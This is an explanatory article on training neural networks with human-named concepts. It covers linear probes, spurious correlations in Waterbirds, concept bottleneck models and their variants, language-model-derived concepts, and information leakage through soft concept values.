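# Training neural networks with human-understandable concepts: effects on generalisation and interpretability

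## What does it mean to train a network with concepts?

Training a neural network with concepts means teaching it, alongside its main task, to represent properties that people can name, such as "bone spur" or "striped wing". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) opens with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a model's help. When the model rates an x-ray as severe, she wants to know whether it detected a bone spur, and what grade it would have given if it had not. She can't find this out from most networks, because they are trained only on x-rays and grades and have no component labelled "bone spur".

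A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. A concept label records whether, or how strongly, the concept is present in one training example. A standard model is a network that goes from input to answer without concept labels. The main drawback of training with concepts is that someone, sometimes a specialist, has to supply the labels. Researchers hope this training will produce networks that people can understand and correct, and that stay accurate when the data change.

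### Reading a concept from activations

As an input passes through a network, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but they may hold information about a concept all the same. A linear probe is a way to check. It is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the activations of a network, using examples with and without the concept:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

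Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a layer has three units and an x-ray produces the activations $h = (3, 5, 1)$. A probe for "bone spur" has the weights $w = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$ and a bias of zero. The score is $0.6 \times 3 + 0 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.0$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73. A second x-ray with activations $(1, 5, 2)$ scores $-1.0$, a probability of 0.27. The second unit has the largest activation in both x-rays, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the score. The concept is represented by a combination of the first and third units rather than by any single unit.

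The weights also define a concept direction, along which a concept's presence can vary in the space of activations. Moving the first x-ray's activations one step along $w$, to $(3.6, 5, 0.2)$, raises the probe's probability to 0.88. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made such directions a standard tool with *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They define a concept by a set of examples, such as photographs of striped things, and fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of those examples from those of random photographs. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then measure how the network's score for "zebra" changes when the activations move slightly towards "striped".

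Probing does not change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. When they probed ResNet-50, a common image classifier, for the class of the image, the probes' error fell from 94% at the first block of layers listed to 31% at the last. Later layers contain no information about the image that earlier ones lacked, so the drop means that the network had put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

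A probe's results are easy to over-interpret, though. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues refit each direction, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and reject it unless the results agree. Even a stable direction reflects the example pictures used to fit it, which may not match the full meaning of the word. When they sorted photographs of stripes by their "CEO" direction, pinstripes ranked highest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's use in language research and cautions that it has a range of limitations despite its apparent success. For the radiologist, the most important limitation is that a probe can find "bone spur" in a network's activations even when the network's grade does not depend on it.

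### A bird classifier that relies on the background

The second hope concerns a trained network's performance on data unlike its training data. Such a difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift, and inputs from the changed data are called out-of-distribution.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in most of the training data but not in general. The dataset makes it easy to measure a common failure, in which a network learns to identify waterbirds by the water behind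 them and then misclassifies waterbirds on land.

A model can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on one group of images. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

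People hope that a network that reasons from concepts such as wings and beaks will be easier to understand and will still work when the background changes, but a network can have either property without the other.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a method from Sagawa and colleagues, makes a network more robust without making its decisions easier to understand. It minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% with a strong penalty on large weights, and to 86.0% with early stopping. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO and 86.7% for a method that needs group labels only for validation. The training uses no named concepts, so it doesn't help a birdwatcher find out why the network chose "waterbird".

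These gains can also hold for fewer kinds of shift than they appear to. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the Waterbirds minority group, and most of the existing methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. One of them, PDE, dropped by about 34.7% under a shift of the minority group. A claim of robustness therefore always needs to specify the shift, whether or not the method uses concepts.

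A network can also be easy to interpret but generalise poorly if its concepts are badly chosen. For example, a bird classifier might predict "water in background" and "long beak", then work out the species from those two values. Anyone can follow its reasoning, but it will misclassify a duck on a lawn. Choosing sensible concepts doesn't remove the risk, since the network may learn to infer "webbed feet" from the presence of water. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and they note that a network that relies on spurious correlations can score well on concept accuracy if the validation data share the same bias.

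### Where the concepts go

Methods differ in where they put the concepts and in how strictly the answer depends on them. The strictest is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in which a concept encoder maps the input to concept values and a label predictor maps only those values to the answer. The radiologist can read the value for "bone spur", change it, and see how the grade changes.

Other methods, known as concept-level regularisation, keep the ordinary route from input to answer and add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The extra term may penalise the network for failing to predict the concepts, or for relying on a concept that it should ignore. This can shape what the network learns, but it gives the radiologist less control over the answer. Koh and colleagues point out that if the network predicts the concepts alongside the answer, rather than computing the answer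 from them, changing a concept prediction at test time does not change the answer.

A third family of methods works on the activations during training. If a concept direction for "water background" is available, a researcher can remove that component from every activation vector as the network learns, so that later layers cannot use that direction to detect the background. For activations $h$ and a concept direction $v$ of length 1, the edited vector is $h - (h \cdot v)v$. In the bone-spur example above, this turns $(3, 5, 1)$ into $(2.4, 5, 1.8)$, and the probe's score falls from 1.0 to 0. Adding the concept or penalising its strength works on the same principle. The network may still encode the same information along another direction.

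These families overlap. Some models have both a bottleneck and a side channel, a path by which information reaches the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. A side channel helps when the concept list is incomplete, but it weakens control, because the bone spur may still affect the prediction through the side channel after the radiologist has set its value to zero.

### Three meanings of "intervention"

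Researchers use the word "intervention" for three quite different acts, and it pays to give each its own name.

Concept correction replaces a predicted concept value with the right one at test time. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, gives the example of a model that wrongly detects a bed, with a strength of 0.8, in a photograph of a living room. When a user sets that value to zero, the answer changes from "bedroom" to "living room" with no retraining. The correction doesn't change the model, so it applies only to that photograph, and the model may well make the same mistake on the next one.

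A model edit is a lasting change to how a trained model uses a concept. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) remove an unwanted concept by setting to zero every weight that involves it in the layer that takes the concepts as input. The concept then has no influence through that layer, whatever the input, and nobody has to inspect individual images. They report that, on standard bias tests, this worked about as well as methods that need retraining or group labels.

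A training-time intervention adds, removes or penalises a concept inside the network while the network is learning. This changes the network's final weights, so any benefit must appear in the finished model without further help from a user.

All three change only the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" can improve the predicted grade, even if reducing the patient's swelling would not help the arthritis.

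### Attributes before 2020

The idea predates the deep networks it is now used to train. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 separate classifiers for attributes such as "sunglasses", "gray hair" and "round jaw". A final classifier compared the scores for two photographs to predict whether they showed the same person. Online workers supplied over 125,000 confirmed labels in a month, for less than $5,000. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 photographs, the attributes alone gave 83.62% accuracy.

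Kumar and colleagues also found that many useful features of a face have no concise name, a problem that remains in the field. They therefore added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a mouth or a nose resembles that of a particular reference person. The combination reached 85.29%, while people shown the same pairs scored 99.20%.

In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which there were no training images, which a standard classifier cannot do. The system learned attributes such as shape and colour from other images, then identified a new animal from a description of its attributes. The dataset's current page, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), lists 30,475 images of 50 animal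 classes, with 85 attribute values for each class.

End-to-end networks then became more accurate than concept-based ones. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reported 97.35% accuracy on the face benchmark, and *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reported 99.63% a year later. Neither system compared faces by named attributes. DeepFace also learned from four million identity-labelled photographs, so its architecture alone doesn't explain its accuracy. Still, the results left the impression that using named concepts makes networks less accurate, and bottlenecks were still used mainly where training examples were scarce.

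They came back into use around 2018 for particular tasks, including diagnosing retinal disease. In 2020 Koh and colleagues gave the general method its present name and showed that it could compete with standard models on two tasks. In their survey, Knab and colleagues count 2 CBM papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### Birds and knees

Those two tasks come with datasets that recur throughout the research, and both have quirks that affect what a result on them can prove.

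CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker without expert knowledge made each annotation, and workers described the same belly colour differently, some as "red" and others as "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow gets the label "black wings". They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote.

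The vote removes this noise, but it also erases differences within a species, where males and females can look different, as can young and old birds. Every bird of a species therefore gets the same concept labels. The network can learn from these labels which species share a feature, but they add no information about an individual bird beyond what its species already implies.

The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each representing one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduce to four levels. Radiologists assessed 18 other features. Koh and colleagues excluded eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because they were too rare to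 learn well. The remaining 10 concepts cover bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at various places in the knee.

In OAI, each knee has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different concepts. But most of the features were recorded only for participants with signs of arthritis in at least one knee, and the dataset's processing fills in zeros for everyone else. More importantly, radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, which makes OAI close to an ideal case for a bottleneck. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that bottlenecks will work on tasks where nobody has agreed on the right list of concepts.

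Koh and colleagues also used the two datasets to test whether training with concepts is necessary, or whether a probe on a standard model would do. On CUB, linear probes got about 9% of the concept values wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On OAI, the best probe had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.68 standard deviations, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The standard models had learned a good deal about beaks and bone spurs without concept labels, but less than the networks trained to represent them. Even an accurate probe would not have let the radiologist answer her second question, because it is unclear how to change the activations so that "bone spur" changes and nothing else does.

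## How is a concept bottleneck model built and trained?

A concept bottleneck model gives each concept its own unit from the start of training, so researchers don't need a probe to find the concept afterwards. Koh and colleagues showed that two changes turn an ordinary network into one. The first is to resize a layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, 10 for the knee x-rays and 112 for the birds. The second is to add a concept loss, a term that grows as a unit's value moves away from its concept's label. The layers up to and including the resized one form the concept encoder, $g$, and the rest form the label predictor, $f$.

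For an input $x$, the encoder computes a list of concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the model's answer is

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

Training requires concept labels, but using the finished model does not, because the encoder supplies the values.

Koh and colleagues built their encoders from existing image classifiers. For the knee task, they used ResNet-18, already trained on everyday photographs, followed by a label predictor of three small layers. For the bird task, they used Inception-v3, a larger classifier, with a single linear layer as the label predictor, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the 112 concept values.

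### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a knee model has just three concepts: bone spur, narrowed joint space and sclerosis. For one x-ray the encoder outputs the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The label predictor is linear, with these weights:

$$\hat{y} = 0.1 + 1.0\,\hat{c}_{\text{spur}} + 1.2\,\hat{c}_{\text{narrowing}} + 0.5\,\hat{c}_{\text{sclerosis}}$$

The predicted grade is $0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7$, on a scale from 0 to 3. The radiologist can see that the bone spur contributed 0.9 of this, more than anything else. To see what the grade would have been without the spur, she sets its value to zero and gets 0.8.

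The real knee model has a non-linear label predictor, so its grade doesn't split into separate contributions like this. She can still change a value and run the label predictor again.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Each training example consists of an input $x^{(i)}$, its concept labels $c^{(i)}$ and the correct answer $y^{(i)}$. Let $L_Y$ be the loss on the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the loss on concept $j$. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in what the label predictor receives during training and in whether $L_Y$ is used to update the encoder.

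In independent training, the two halves never meet until the model is finished:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

During training, the label predictor takes the true concept labels as input. At test time it takes the encoder's predictions instead, which include kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data.

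Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then freezes it and trains the label predictor on its outputs:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

If the encoder is unreliable on sclerosis, the label predictor can learn to give sclerosis less weight.

Joint training fits both halves at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

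The weight $\lambda$ sets how much errors on the concepts count relative to errors on the final label. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept term vanishes, leaving a standard model whose middle units have no fixed meaning. As $\lambda$ grows towards infinity, the concept labels alone determine the encoder and the label predictor adapts to the encoder's output, which amounts to sequential training.

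Between these extremes, joint training can make a concept less accurate to improve the answer. Suppose the true grade in the example above is 2, and the labels mark the spur and the narrowing as present and sclerosis as absent. With squared errors, the loss on the answer is $(1.7 - 2)^2 = 0.09$ and the concept loss is $0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.30$. If the encoder's value for sclerosis rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the grade becomes exactly 2, but the concept loss triples to 0.90. The total loss then rises from 0.39 to 0.90 with $\lambda = 1$, but falls from 0.093 to 0.009 with $\lambda = 0.01$. With the smaller $\lambda$, training therefore pushes the encoder towards the higher value, even though the knee has no sclerosis.

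Koh and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best predictions on validation data while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task. These values aren't comparable because the tasks use different losses and different numbers of concepts. On the knee task, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 was too low to keep the concept values close to their labels.

A smaller design choice is whether to give the label predictor raw scores or probabilities for yes-or-no concepts. The encoder computes a raw score for each concept, which the logistic function can turn into a probability. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives the raw scores. When Koh and colleagues gave it probabilities in a joint model, the share of birds it misclassified rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes training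 harder.

No training scheme has become standard, and Knab and colleagues find all three in use in their survey. Joint training lets the two halves of the model adapt to each other, but it can cause leakage, in which concept values carry information about the answer beyond what the named concepts mean. Independent training reduces leakage, but it needs concept labels for both halves.

### Accuracy in 2020

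The founding results came from models that are now six years old, but they still shape the debate about the drawbacks of a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard model and a multitask model. The multitask model predicts the answer from the input in the usual way, but its training includes an extra loss that makes its last layer predictive of the concepts.

| Model | Birds (CUB): share misclassified | Knees (OAI): typical error in grade |
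|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.441 |
| Multitask | 0.162 | 0.425 |

On the bird data, sending every prediction through the concepts raised the error by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The standard model also had a layer of 112 units, and removing it barely changed the error (0.173), so the narrowness of the layer doesn't explain the difference. The multitask model had the lowest error. Concept labels were therefore useful for training, but requiring the model to predict from the concepts alone raised error by more than the labels reduced it.

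On the knee data, the sequential and joint models did better than the standard model. The gain of 0.023 is small on a four-level scale, but larger than the variation between training runs.

The error rates for the bird attributes, 3% for the bottleneck models and 9% for probes on a standard model, overstate how well both detect the attributes. An average attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a model could get an error rate of about 10% by answering "absent" every time. Koh and colleagues therefore weighted the loss towards the rarer label. They also reported the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, and was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes.

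The largest benefit was needing less data. On the knee data, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird data, the joint model was only slightly better than the standard one when data were scarce. This is probably because the knee concept labels describe each individual knee, while a bird's concept labels are determined by its species.

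A radiologist has to provide the knee labels, so training on fewer x-rays means more annotation work. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new training example may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor who is already reading an x-ray can add a few annotations with little effort.

### When the concept list leaves something out

A bottleneck works only as well as its list of concepts allows. Suppose two species of gull differ only in leg colour, and the list doesn't include it. Both species then have the same true concept values, so no label predictor can use those values to tell them apart. Completeness measures how much of the information needed for the task a concept set contains. Formally, a set is complete if the input $x$ provides no further information about the answer $y$ once the concepts $c$ are known.

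Adding more concepts does not always help. When Koh and colleagues included rare knee features, which they later dropped, their models graded knees less accurately.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of an incomplete concept list by deleting concepts. They cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22, and those in AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 to 9. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. The rest of this section explains the designs in the last three rows. The concept embedding model and the residual stochastic CBM relax the bottleneck, while the stochastic CBM keeps it strict.

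| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
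| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With the full lists, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy. But both lists are artificially complete, and few real tasks come with one like them. Every species has one fixed pattern of attributes, so a predictor that receives the true pattern can look up the species and be right 100% of the time.

With nine concepts, the plain CBM falls 24 points behind the standard model on the animals. On the birds with 22 concepts, the shortfall comes partly from missing information but mostly from errors in the encoder. A linear predictor given the true concept values reaches 84.9%, while the CBM, which has to predict those values from the photograph, reaches 47.9%.

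Small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference. The standard model does not use concept labels, yet its accuracy on the birds differs by almost 4 points between the two versions of the dataset, so the training set-up alone may shift results by that much.

### Giving each concept a pair of vectors

The concept embedding model closes nearly all of the gap on the animals by giving each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number for each concept with a vector, built in four steps:

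1. A network turns the input into a list of activations.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn these activations into a pair of vectors, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent".
3. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}$$

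If the vectors for "bone spur" are $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the probability of a spur is 0.8, the mixture is $0.8 \times (2, 1) + 0.2 \times (-1, 0) = (1.4, 0.8)$. The label predictor, usually a linear layer, receives the mixtures for all the concepts joined end to end. A user who is certain the spur is there can set the probability to 1, which changes the mixture to $(2, 1)$.

Training minimises the loss on the answer plus a weighted concept loss, as in a joint CBM. The concept loss trains the probabilities to match the labels, but it doesn't apply to the vectors, which can encode any other information that helps predict the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also randomly replace some of the probabilities with the true labels during training, a technique they call RandInt, so that the trained model responds well when a user corrects a concept.

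The model has extra capacity because the vectors depend on the input. Two knees with a spur can have different vectors for "present", and the difference might reflect the spur's size or something unrelated to spurs. In Marcou and colleagues' test, the concept embedding model classified 91.9% of the animals correctly from nine concepts, while a linear predictor given the true values of those concepts classified 76.2% correctly. The vectors almost certainly carried information about the animal that the nine concept names don't cover, which makes the higher accuracy possible but also makes it harder to say what the model's concepts mean.

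A separate vector for absence also addresses the ambiguity of single numbers. Knab and colleagues point out that a value near zero in an ordinary CBM can mean the concept is absent, the evidence for it is weak, or its status is unknown.

### Unlabelled units and uncertain concepts

A more direct way to make up for missing concepts is to add unlabelled "residual" units beside the named ones and let training determine what they represent. In a variant called the hybrid post-hoc CBM, a second predictor works directly from the network's internal representation, and the model adds this predictor's output to the concept-based prediction.

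Both designs are side channels, which can cause concept corrections to lose their effect. When Marcou and colleagues gave a model 500 residual units and no safeguard, correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prefer vectors tied to concepts, since information in an unlabelled unit doesn't belong to any concept.

Other designs keep the same list of concepts but represent uncertainty about them. Knab and colleagues describe probabilistic CBMs, introduced in 2023, as treating each concept as a distribution instead of a single value. The model draws samples from this distribution and compares them with learned reference points for "present" and "absent". A wide distribution indicates to the user that the model is unsure of that concept.

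Stochastic CBMs, from 2024, also model how concepts vary together. For example, a bird with a red breast is likely to have red underparts too. An ordinary CBM doesn't model such links explicitly. As Marcou and colleagues explain, the network outputs an average raw score for every concept in an image and a covariance for every pair, which together define a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The model then draws sets of scores from this distribution, turns each set into yes-or-no values and averages the resulting predictions.

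The covariances let one correction update several concepts. If a user fixes the score of concept 1 at $z_1$, the average score of concept 2 moves from $\mu_2$ to

$$\mu_2' = \mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(z_1 - \mu_1)$$

where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the two scores and $\Sigma_{11}$ is the variance of the first. Say that "red breast" and "red underparts" both have an average score of $-1$, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A user who sees a red breast sets the first score to 2. The second then becomes $-1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 1.4$, and at that score the probability of red underparts is 0.80, up from 0.27.

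This does not help when the concept list is incomplete, and on the animal dataset with nine concepts, the stochastic CBM performed about as well as the plain one. Marcou and colleagues' model adds 20 unlabelled residual units to the same Gaussian distribution, so correcting a named concept also shifts the residual units that vary with it. An extra loss trains the model to predict well when all the named concepts have their true values. Its accuracy was similar to that of the concept embedding model on the animal dataset and somewhat higher on the bird dataset. One drawback is that the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables. Another is that a correction affects the residual units only if the model has learned covariances that link them to the concepts.

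### Concepts from a language model

All the models so far need a person to list the concepts and label every training example. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses pretrained models for both jobs. The method relies on CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions and can score how well any phrase matches any image.

First, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, lists the features most important for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases that match few training images according to CLIP.

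Next, CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept. These scores take the place of human labels. The researchers keep an existing image classifier frozen as the backbone and train one linear layer on top of it, with one unit per concept, so that each unit's values follow CLIP's scores for its concept. Let $q_i$ be the values of unit $i$ across the training images and $P_i$ the corresponding CLIP scores, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

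$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot P_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3 \rVert\,\lVert P_i^3 \rVert}$$

in which the cubes apply to each value separately and give more weight to the images that match the concept strongly. A unit that scores below 0.45 on validation images is dropped from the model along with its concept.

Finally, a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concept values. A penalty drives most of its weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read.

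The method produced the first CBM for ImageNet, a benchmark with over a million training images, using 4,505 concepts. This model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a standard model on the same backbone. The accuracies were 74.3% against 76.7% on the bird images, and 43.7% against 48.6% on Places365, a scene-recognition dataset. Some of this loss comes from sparsity rather than the concepts, since a standard model with an equally sparse last layer reached 74.4% on ImageNet.

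The wording of the prompts matters if the concepts are meant to make a model robust. Asking for the things most often seen around a class is likely to produce backgrounds, such as water for a duck, and so add a spurious correlation to the bottleneck as a named concept. For the birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the question about important features, which also produced a shorter list of 211 concepts.

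Later systems changed how the concepts are chosen and checked. LaBo, also from 2023, has a language model propose a large pool of candidates for each class, then selects a subset in which each concept adds something the others lack. VLG-CBM, from 2024, uses an object detector that searches an image for things described in words, so a concept has to correspond to something visible.

A model can be accurate even if its list of concepts is poor. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes earlier findings that a model can stay accurate with random concepts unrelated to the task, provided that it has nearly as many concepts as its image representation has dimensions. The values of that many concepts together preserve most of the representation, whatever the concepts are called. VLG-CBM's developers therefore proposed reporting the number of effective concepts, which is the average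 number that a model uses to predict each class. Wang and Paschke limit how many concepts can affect any one prediction by arranging the classes in a tree, where the model uses only a small set of concepts to choose each branch.

### Concepts discovered inside the network

A language model chooses concepts without information about what the image encoder can detect. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that such concepts may miss the variation in a particular dataset or be hard for the encoder to tell apart. The alternative is to find patterns in the encoder's activations and then name them.

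The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Discover-then-Name, from 2024, applied one to CLIP and then named the features. *Concepts from Representations* also starts from CLIP. It collects the images that activate each feature most strongly and has a multimodal language model summarise what they have in common. A language model then scores the concepts. It is instructed to favour those that are visible and useful for telling classes apart, and to mark down shortcuts such as descriptions of the background.

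Dictionaries of this kind contain thousands of features, far more than a person can check. AnyBottle, a method published in October 2026, is designed to keep only the ones that a task needs. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, begin with a frozen backbone and a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations. They also train a "teacher", a small standard network that predicts the answer from the same backbone without any concepts. The bottleneck then grows by one concept per round:

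1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with the concepts chosen so far, and compute the residual $R$, the part that they fail to explain.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher's prediction but not to the bottleneck's.
3. Shortlist the features that are active in those regions, and score each by how well its activations $c_j$ line up with the residual: $s_j = \lVert c_j^\top R \rVert / \lVert c_j \rVert$.
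4. Add the feature with the highest score, retrain the label predictor, and repeat until the accuracy is close to the teacher's or stops improving.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws. Round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

Once the list is complete, a final stage of training lets the model work with only part of it. At each step, the researchers cut the list off at a random point and train the label predictor on the concepts before the cut. The finished model can then go through the concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two active concepts to recognise a gorilla in one photograph with 90% confidence, and 14 to recognise an ice bear in a difficult photograph with 95% confidence. Finally, the researchers name the selected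 features using an automated system that tests what each one responds to.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. Choosing features at random took 231 concepts and left a gap of 2.1 points. On text, AnyBottle reached 90.4% accuracy on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, with about 94 concepts, and 76.0% on sentences from medical abstracts with about 100. Both accuracies were within 0.2 points of the teacher's.

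These are good results for models without human concept labels, but the comparison is narrow. The teacher is a small network on a frozen backbone, so the gap measures how much the bottleneck reduces performance on that backbone, not how far the model is from the best available classifier. Most of the image datasets are also small, with 7 to 20 classes, and the largest has 102.

The method also depends on a good teacher. For AG News, Stammer and colleagues tried a weaker teacher that took its answers directly from a language model's next-word probabilities. AnyBottle then reached only 70.5%, although a linear classifier that could use the whole dictionary reached 88.3%. Because each round rewards agreement with the teacher, a teacher that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them will produce a bottleneck that does the same.

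Stammer and colleagues expect people to catch such shortcuts by reading the list of concepts, which is realistic when the list has a few dozen entries. The list was longest for the only medical image dataset, which covers seven kinds of skin lesion. On that dataset, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

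## Do the concepts in a bottleneck mean what their names say?

Reading a model's concept values can expose a shortcut only if each value represents the concept it is named after, and a concept bottleneck model doesn't guarantee this. Training teaches the "bone spur" unit to match the bone-spur labels, but the unit can still carry other information or infer the spur from an unrelated part of the x-ray.

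### How two similar numbers can reveal the answer

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains leakage with an example in which a model must tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Every animal in the data has both, so the true concept labels are the same for cats and dogs, and a label predictor that received them would have to guess.

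But the encoder outputs soft values, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, and joint training can adjust them slightly. Say it gives cats 0.64 for fur and 0.62 for tail, and gives dogs 0.62 for fur and 0.64 for tail. A person would conclude that both animals probably have fur and a tail. The label predictor can magnify the difference:

$$P(\text{cat}) = \sigma\big(200\,(\hat{c}_{\text{fur}} - \hat{c}_{\text{tail}})\big)$$

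For a cat this gives $\sigma(4) = 0.98$, and for a dog $\sigma(-4) = 0.02$. The model is almost always right, although neither concept separates the classes.

This code barely raises the concept loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the encoder gives to the correct label, summed over the two concepts. The concept loss would be 0.9241 if the encoder gave both animals 0.63 for both concepts, and it is 0.9243 with the code. The loss on the answer falls from 0.69 to 0.02, so the code would lower the total loss even if the concept loss counted 1,000 times as much as the loss on the answer.

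The code also makes the model respond badly to accurate corrections from a user. Someone who sees fur in a photograph of a dog may set "fur" to 1. The label predictor then computes $200 \times (1 - 0.64) = 72$ and classifies the dog as a cat with near certainty.

### The assumption behind a bottleneck

Without leakage, a bottleneck can match a standard model only if its concept set is complete, so that the input adds nothing to what the true concepts reveal about the answer:

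$$I(y; x \mid c) = 0$$

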